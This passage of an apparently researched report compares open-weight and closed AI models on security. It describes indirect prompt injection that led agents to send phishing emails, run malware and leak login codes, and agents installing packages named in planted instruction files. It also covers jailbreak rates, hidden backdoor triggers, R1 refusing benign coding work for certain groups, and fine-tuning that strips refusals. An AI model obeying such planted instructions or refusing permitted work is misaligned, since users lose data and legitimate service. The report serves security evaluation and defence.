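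A programmer should therefore also check who publishes the package, how old it is and whether the project's own website gives that name. Companies can let their staff install only packages from an approved list. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists blunt and laborious, but more effective than checking that a name exists.

*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented package names while the model writes. This has the same weakness if the list of permitted names includes everything in the registry. Someone with the model's weights can add such a control, but the customer of a closed model normally depends on the provider to add it.

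Programmers can pin a package by recording its exact version, ideally with a digital fingerprint of the file, so that every later installation fetches the same code. Pinning keeps out malicious updates to a package that was safe when the team chose it, but it doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious.

Reviewers need to read the code as well as the package names. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend particular care with programs in C, which had the most flaws in most models, and with any code that writes logs. They also advise teams to repeat security tests whenever they change models. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, in most of the 16 categories the researchers examined closely. Teams can also put safe functions in the prompt, because models tend to use the functions they find there. In one Python task, the prompt imported an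 unsafe function for loading data, and most of the programs used it.

Review is easiest to skip when an agent installs packages by itself. TrendAI found that coding agents with web search invented about half as many names as models without it. But Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

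Agents can also get an unsafe package name from a document. Many websites now publish files of instructions for AI agents, and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references to unclaimed names in such files on 120 domains. The researchers registered one such package name, and a large company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). The model had not invented the name, so a lower rate of invented names would not have prevented this. A company can prevent both kinds of attack by allowing its agents to install only packages that a person has approved.

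## DeepSeek in security tests: openness or developer?

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading mail, changing a calendar or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, hoping an agent will read and follow them. Security researchers call this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. In September 2025 a US government centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's open-weight models were far easier to hijack than those built on leading American models. Most of the American models in the evaluation were closed, but one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight, which helps to separate the effect of openness from that of the developer.

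### What the American evaluation found

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It also tested four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability.

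The hijacking test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, as Tom's Hardware notes. As NIST explained in an earlier post, an agent gets a legitimate task, such as summarising an inbox, and comes across text telling it to do something malicious, such as forwarding the user's login codes. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents based on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives some of the underlying figures, which the table combines with NIST's.

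| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tries to send out two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Model answers openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Model agrees with misleading Chinese state claims, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Model agrees with misleading Chinese state claims, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

Hijacking mainly endangers the person using the agent. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, so the danger is to other people. A hospital that wants an agent to sort its mail should therefore care most about the first row. The last two rows need the same caution as the denial ratios in mortgage lending. NIST highlights that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, but for V3.1 in English the difference was only two or three percentage points.

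### gpt-oss as the open-weight comparison

gpt-oss is a good match for R1-0528 because both have open weights and their abilities are similar. On a standard test of software repairs, gpt-oss solved 42.6% of the problems and R1-0528 solved 44.6%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. GPT-5 solved 63.0%. gpt-oss was better at the two cybersecurity tests and worse at science questions.

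NIST's summary combines the American models into one figure for jailbreaks, but that figure still limits how badly gpt-oss can have done. Suppose the 8% is a simple average of all four models, and the three closed ones answered no malicious requests at all:

highest possible rate for gpt-oss = 4 × 8% = 32%

That is about a third of R1-0528's 94%. The true rate was probably much lower, since Ticong reports 5% to 12% for the American models. The comparison is less useful for hijacking, because NIST's twelvefold figure refers to "frontier" American models and may exclude gpt-oss.

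DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that jailbreaks raised R1's rate of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9%. With the company's risk-control system, R1 rejected 79.8% of the jailbreak requests. The paper concludes that open models are more exposed because local copies run without such a system.

The filter matters, but it can't explain the gap between R1-0528 and gpt-oss. Ticong reports that CAISI ran model weights locally instead of using the developers' services, which was possible only for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, so neither R1-0528 nor gpt-oss would have had its developer's filters. Training, which the developer controls, is the likelier cause.

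Even the developer's name is only a rough guide to how well a model resists jailbreak attacks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested two later open-weight models from DeepSeek and found that the attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time against V3.2 and 45.3% of the time against its variant V3.2-Speciale. A company installing one of these models therefore could not rely on test results for the other.

gpt-oss's good result also has limits. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that no version of gpt-oss gave adequate protection by itself, especially in conversation. A common jailbreak is also an easier test than an attacker who fine-tunes the weights to remove refusals.

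### Was the report political?

The government presented the evaluation in openly political terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. Politics may also have delayed earlier results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated.

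In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls CAISI's report a "political hit piece". Hartford makes models without safety refusals, and so has a stake in how people regard them. The essay points out that CAISI presented no evidence of spyware or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) in the weights. It also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, tested no early American models, and looked for Chinese bias but not American bias.

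Hartford's claim that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models is wrong, because gpt-oss was one of the four comparators. A fair criticism is that one is too few. Without Meta's Llama or the French Mistral models, the evaluation can't show whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or OpenAI unusually careful. CAISI also omitted Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that Hansen notes had produced misinformation and hateful language.

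DeepSeek's own paper reports a similar weakness in R1, so the main jailbreak finding is hard to dismiss as propaganda. Other researchers can repeat that kind of hijacking test because AgentDojo is public, but they can't check the private benchmarks in the same way. The lack of a test for American bias is also a gap, though it doesn't make the measurements of Chinese bias wrong.

Hartford suggests that sceptics run DeepSeek's weights on their own computers and watch the network to confirm that no data leaves. This answers the fear that the model file itself spies on its users, but not the hijacking result. In CAISI's tests, agents gave away login details through tools they had for legitimate work, and an attacker can exploit such tools without any backdoor in the model.

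### Trigger words and insecure code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a test of whether political bias can affect work unrelated to politics. The test used 50 programming tasks, including database and encryption work. The researchers added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs" to the model's standing instructions. They tried 121 combinations of phrases, including one with nothing added, and sent each version of each task five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model (121 × 50 × 5).

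Another language model graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

Without any added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, puts a Western open-weight model at 16%, so R1 was not unusually careless to begin with. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%:

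relative increase = (27.2 − 19) ÷ 19 ≈ 43%

CrowdStrike rounds this up to "almost 50%" and describes it as an increase of "up to 50%" in its introduction. The increase was 8.2 percentage points.

This figure is less reliable than it looks. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at baseline. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one comparison in 35. With 120 combinations to compare with the baseline, three or four could show such a gap even if the phrases had no effect. Uren suspects that CrowdStrike chose its most dramatic example. The company writes that references to Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made code significantly less secure, but it doesn't publish the rates for each group.

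The refusals are stronger evidence. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning and then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the weights without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the refusals must come from the weights themselves.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply taught it to associate certain groups with negative things. This association could then have affected the code it writes. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. CrowdStrike presents this explanation as a hypothesis and had no access to DeepSeek's training process.

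Openness is an unlikely cause here too, because the Western models CrowdStrike describes also have open weights. The smaller Llama-based version of R1, which DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, often showed even more extreme biases. That suggests the bias can pass from one developer's model to another's through training data.

CrowdStrike sells protection against security threats, and its post ends with an offer of a free trial. This commercial interest is a reason to want the rates the post left out. However, its advice to test a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used requires no purchase and favours no vendor.

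### Political slant in other models

CAISI repeated its test of political narratives on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, much like R1-0528's, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures cannot be compared with those for DeepSeek V3.1 in the table above.

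The Kimi result doesn't fit Just Security's claim that CAISI has found this alignment growing stronger with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Chinese. A buyer who tested Kimi only in English would have missed most of the slant.

The slant can affect subjects far from China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, covers questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

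Closed American models have a related problem. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. These percentages compare each model's Chinese answers with its own English ones, so they don't mean that Claude repeats more propaganda than DeepSeek.

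The researchers traced the effect to training data. They found Chinese state media in a public collection of training text, and the closed models could reproduce some of the media's distinctive phrases. To test whether such material changes a model, they fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The fine-tuned model gave the answer more favorable to Beijing nearly 80% of the time. They could not run the same experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models.

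Both open-weight and closed models also refuse political requests. The Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, asked ten models for material criticising political leaders. The average refusal rate was 34% for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4, which is closed, and Llama 4 Maverick, which has open weights, both refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. A model can therefore be slanted even if it is closed or its developer is American.

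### GLM-5.2 and attacks that adapt

CAISI published no hijacking results for Kimi, but in July 2026 it reported some for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a private test with simulated email, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model. For each malicious task and each place to hide it, CAISI chose the attack that had worked best in a separate trial, as a real attacker might. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

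A second test used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task, hidden in one place, and CAISI describes GLM-5.2's advantage over other open-weight models as probable. Even so, a Chinese open-weight model did well on a hijacking test nine months after DeepSeek's did badly on a different one, so neither open weights nor Chinese origin makes a model easy to hijack. Because the tests differed, they don't measure how much Chinese models improved. GLM-5.2's result also counts against the charge that CAISI publishes only bad news about Chinese models.

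The remaining gap with the closed models is harder to interpret. CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched on, while the open-weight models ran without any, as they would on a customer's own server. These tests included no American open-weight model. The closed models' lead may therefore come from better training, filters, or both.

Closed models are not safe from hijacking either. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but succeeded far more often with some than with others. More capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was rare.

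The type of attack can also change the ranking. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested resource hijacking attacks, which exploit how agents use resources. Within the same agent software, the attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against the closed GPT-5.5, the most vulnerable of the four models, and 84.1% against the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone who deploys an agent should assume that some attacks will succeed, and should limit what the agent can send, delete or pay for without a person's approval.

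### What an auditor can learn from the weights

An auditor who has the weights can rule out hidden filters, as CrowdStrike did when R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong. The auditor can also retrain a copy to see how a certain kind of data changes it, as the *Nature* researchers did with Llama 2.

A model's written reasoning is less informative than it seems. R1's plans for the Falun Gong programs contained little sign that it would then refuse to write them. An auditor needs to compare many answers, with and without the suspected trigger, instead of relying on the model's stated reasoning.

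This works only for triggers that somebody thinks to test. CrowdStrike looked for words that the Chinese government was likely to find sensitive, but a deliberate backdoor could respond to any phrase. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word pieces, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take more than 30 years. An auditor can therefore show that a model has a particular hidden behaviour but can't show that it has none.

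The weights also don't show why a model behaves as it does. The bias in R1's code could come from deliberate political training, from the text DeepSeek collected, or from an interaction between the two. Finding out which would require DeepSeek's training data and records of its training choices.

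## gpt-oss: testing a model for misuse before its weights are released

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models after their weights were public, when it was too late to withdraw them. A developer that tests a model before releasing its weights can still decide to withhold them. OpenAI ran such tests before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and it published an account of the tests.

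The developer of an open-weight model has to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Developers often judge a model's safety by how many harmful requests it refuses, but that is a poor test here because anyone with the weights can train away the refusals or train the model on new information.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker with expert staff, specialised training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and then to be as capable as possible in either biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release these altered versions.

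OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI that improves itself, but the researchers left self-improvement out of their study because gpt-oss was far from the High level and fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change this.

They compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows the four main biology tests. The figures for human experts come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

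| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | Above the experts' 20% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point higher | Above a strong expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) |
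| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |

The altered model was good at answering questions but poor at working out why experiments failed. The published version scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web access.

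Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. On professional-level competition puzzles it scored three points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. If they are right, general improvements in a later model's abilities as an agent could make it better at hacking, without any special training in security.

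### How strong was the case for release?

OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because of two comparisons. The altered gpt-oss was no more capable overall than o3, which was below OpenAI's High capability threshold. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could download.

The first comparison is less reassuring because o3's own rating was borderline. According to the evaluation group METR (2025), o3 beat the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent, another of its closed models, as High in biology weeks before it released gpt-oss.

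The second comparison depended on timing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI concluded from their scores that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biology capabilities of open models, although gpt-oss itself had not become safer. The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival models, so those models' worst-case abilities are probably higher than their scores suggest. This makes the added risk from gpt-oss look smaller because the models already released posed more risk than the tests showed.

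A baseline that rises with every release can justify a long series of small steps. Suppose a score of 60 on some test would be dangerous and the best open-weight model scores 40. If each new release adds two points, no single developer makes much difference, but the tenth release reaches 60:

score after ten releases = 40 + 10 × 2 = 60

Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Considering absolute risk requires a limit that stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model.

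The limits matter more now than in 2025. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it considered all existing models well below High in cybersecurity. In September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical, the level above High. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, so future tests are less likely to place them below High.

No rule required OpenAI to run the test, and other developers can skip it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They note that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

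### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI says it adopted nine of those, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight.

Several changes made the test more demanding or its results more reliable. An early version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also gave the altered model extra training on lab procedures with deliberate errors, the task where it was furthest behind the experts. It added TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that scientists wrote from their own lab work, so a model can't have memorised the answers from the internet.

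OpenAI declined to test how well an open-weight model could fill in for a closed one when the closed one refuses a request. An attacker could use a stronger closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and gpt-oss for the rest. OpenAI argued that its closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions used in most of the tests, so the results would be weak evidence about real attacks. This is a fair objection to the proposed test, but it doesn't answer how much gpt-oss would help such an attacker.

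METR also asked what results would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. OpenAI first replied that it judges the evidence as a whole. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to the thresholds or whether they have changed since.

The review was narrow in scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the company should release the weights. Reviewers also did not consider what might happen if, for example, a biology start-up with more money than the assumed attacker retrained gpt-oss and published the result. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its report. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.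 In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The researchers come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and EleutherAI, which publishes open-weight models and would benefit from a safe way to do so.

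Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and lets through any document that contains fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents pass this stage. In the second, a small language model estimates whether each remaining document contains the unwanted kind of biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of those in the main phase of training.

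The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that were related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not drop.

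The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of later training on 305 million tokens (word pieces) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Models with safeguards added after training resisted less than a tenth as much. The experiment does not show that the filter would work as well on a leading model, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately stopped training their models once the unfiltered one could answer half the biology questions.

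A filter can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An agent with web search could find such passages itself. The researchers note that a person could use the same search tool, so the model may add little if the information is easy to find. Another safeguard, added after training, made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information at once.

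Filtering can also fail if the developer removes too little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology sources. It did not halve the biology data for o4-mini, a closed model with about the same general capability. Wallace and colleagues found that the two models did about equally well on biology when neither refused to answer. They suggest that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing text. Casper and colleagues conclude that whether filtering works may depend on how the developer designs the filter, and that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare filters.

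### Can later training undo a filter?

Newer experiments suggest that filters can work better than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but also that later training can undo them cheaply. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the rest of the page. Their models were too small for a useful test of dangerous knowledge, so they removed medicine instead and tried to preserve biology. (Rathi works at Anthropic, which sells closed models.)

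The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Its scores on two medical exams fell to about the level of guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of 10,000 training steps, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, costs only about $50 in computing time. They estimate that an attacker with suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse the filter for less than $100. The data may be the harder part, because an attacker has to find it, while researchers who test a filter already have a copy of what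 they removed.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion weights, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting other proteins. Training on the missing sequences restored the ability for no more than about $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so a much larger model might be better protected, but nobody has shown this at the size of gpt-oss-120b.

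Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined a filter with repeated training that pushed the model away from medical text while it was still learning everything else. In a model with about one billion weights, it took 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the ability back to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a filter alone. This is about 20 times as much, but it is still tiny beside the original training, which used about 20 tokens per weight:

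share of original training = 2.09 million ÷ (20 × 1.03 billion) ≈ 0.01%

The method also damaged the model's knowledge of biology slightly more than the filter alone did.

Cybersecurity knowledge may be harder to filter out than biology knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending computers. A model that helps programmers find security flaws before they release their software needs much of the same knowledge as one that helps attackers.

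### gpt-oss on health questions

Most people download gpt-oss for purposes unrelated to weapons. OpenAI expects open models to be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out a hosted service. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a system with 16 gigabytes.

The table gives their scores out of 100 on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI developed from realistic health conversations. Both models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

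| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult conversations) | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus (cases validated by several physicians) | 89.9 | 82.6 |
| *OpenAI's comparison with its closed models* | Close to o3 on the first two tests; well above GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini | Slightly above o1 |

The developer produced these results on its own test, and the closed models in the comparison are now old. The smaller gpt-oss model, which a clinic might choose because of its hardware, scores 15 points lower than the larger one on the main test and almost 20 points lower on the difficult conversations.

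The model card states that gpt-oss does not replace a medical professional and is "not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease". OpenAI cannot enforce this on a hospital's own server. Chinese hospitals adopted DeepSeek partly for diagnosis and treatment advice, so the same could happen with gpt-oss. A high score on health conversations doesn't make a model reliable on facts. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the questions in a general factual test incorrectly, compared with 91% for gpt-oss-20b and 75% for o4-mini.

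gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini also offer a rare comparison between an open-weight model and a closed one of similar ability from the same developer. OpenAI found them about equal on BBQ, a test of social bias, and in their resistance to known jailbreaks. gpt-oss was worse at following an operator's instructions when a user contradicted them. It also gave more wrong answers about public figures (49% against 36%), which OpenAI attributes to its smaller size. The result on BBQ fits the view that publishing a model's weights does not make it more biased, although BBQ does not test medical decisions.

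### When customers fine-tune closed models

Closed models can also lose their safeguards when providers sell fine-tuning as a service and train a private copy of the model on a customer's examples. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) explains that providers do not repeat their full safety training for each copy and assume that the copy will still refuse harmful requests. As with open-weight models, even harmless business data can weaken these refusals, and a malicious customer can deliberately include examples that weaken them.

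Providers mainly respond by scanning the uploaded examples and rejecting sets with too much harmful content, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). This can miss examples that look innocent. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore tested an AI agent that inspects the examples and also compares the model before and after training. In its best set-up, the agent detected 56.2% of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. (Carlini works at Anthropic, and Egler took part in its fellowship programme.)

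Even a 1% false alarm rate causes trouble if few customers are malicious. Suppose 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful:

harmful jobs detected = 100 × 56.2% ≈ 56

harmless jobs flagged = 99,900 × 1% = 999

Only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be harmful, so the provider would need a further check before banning anyone. The provider would also miss 44 harmful jobs, but could catch some of them later by monitoring how customers use their copies.

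A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI is winding down its service, and existing customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. The company's email, as a customer quotes it in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, gives no safety reason, and the customer suspects that OpenAI wants to save money. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Microsoft, by contrast, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for its current customers in February 2026 (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). Companies that lose access to such services may turn to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without any provider checking the data.

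## GLM and Kimi: cyber capability in models anyone can download

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, even a copy of gpt-oss trained for hacking could not complete a simulated network attack without hints. A year later, anyone could download a model that occasionally completed one without hints. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, and its competitor Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Governments, security companies and a rival developer tested these models, so there is unusually good evidence of how well they can hack.

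Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as separate hacking skills. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. An exploit turns that weakness into a working attack.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures the second skill. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with the patch for each, and scores how far the model gets towards taking over the computer.

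| Model | Developer | Announced (2026) | Weights published | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 13 | June 16 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 16 | Planned by July 27 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 14 | August 28 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | Closed | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | Closed | 78.0% |

These scores come from Z.ai, as reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. British and American government testers got almost the same results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

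### How the British institute measured the lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives AISI's first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in this ability, and covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 called for three to ten years, and eight called for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released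 five months before it.

The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has few such simulations, so it considers this weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

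AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models.

The lag may not keep shrinking. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models released in February, but in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest advances AISI had measured. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the two estimates do not prove that the lag has grown.

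All these figures compare what models can do, which may differ from what a criminal can get them to do. In the American assessment of GLM-5.2, testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but public users have to get past those safeguards. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed one that keeps blocking their requests.

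The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek's low price is less useful to an attacker than it looks, because the model did worse on the network attack than a seven-month-old closed model that wasn't a leading model even when it was released.

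### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

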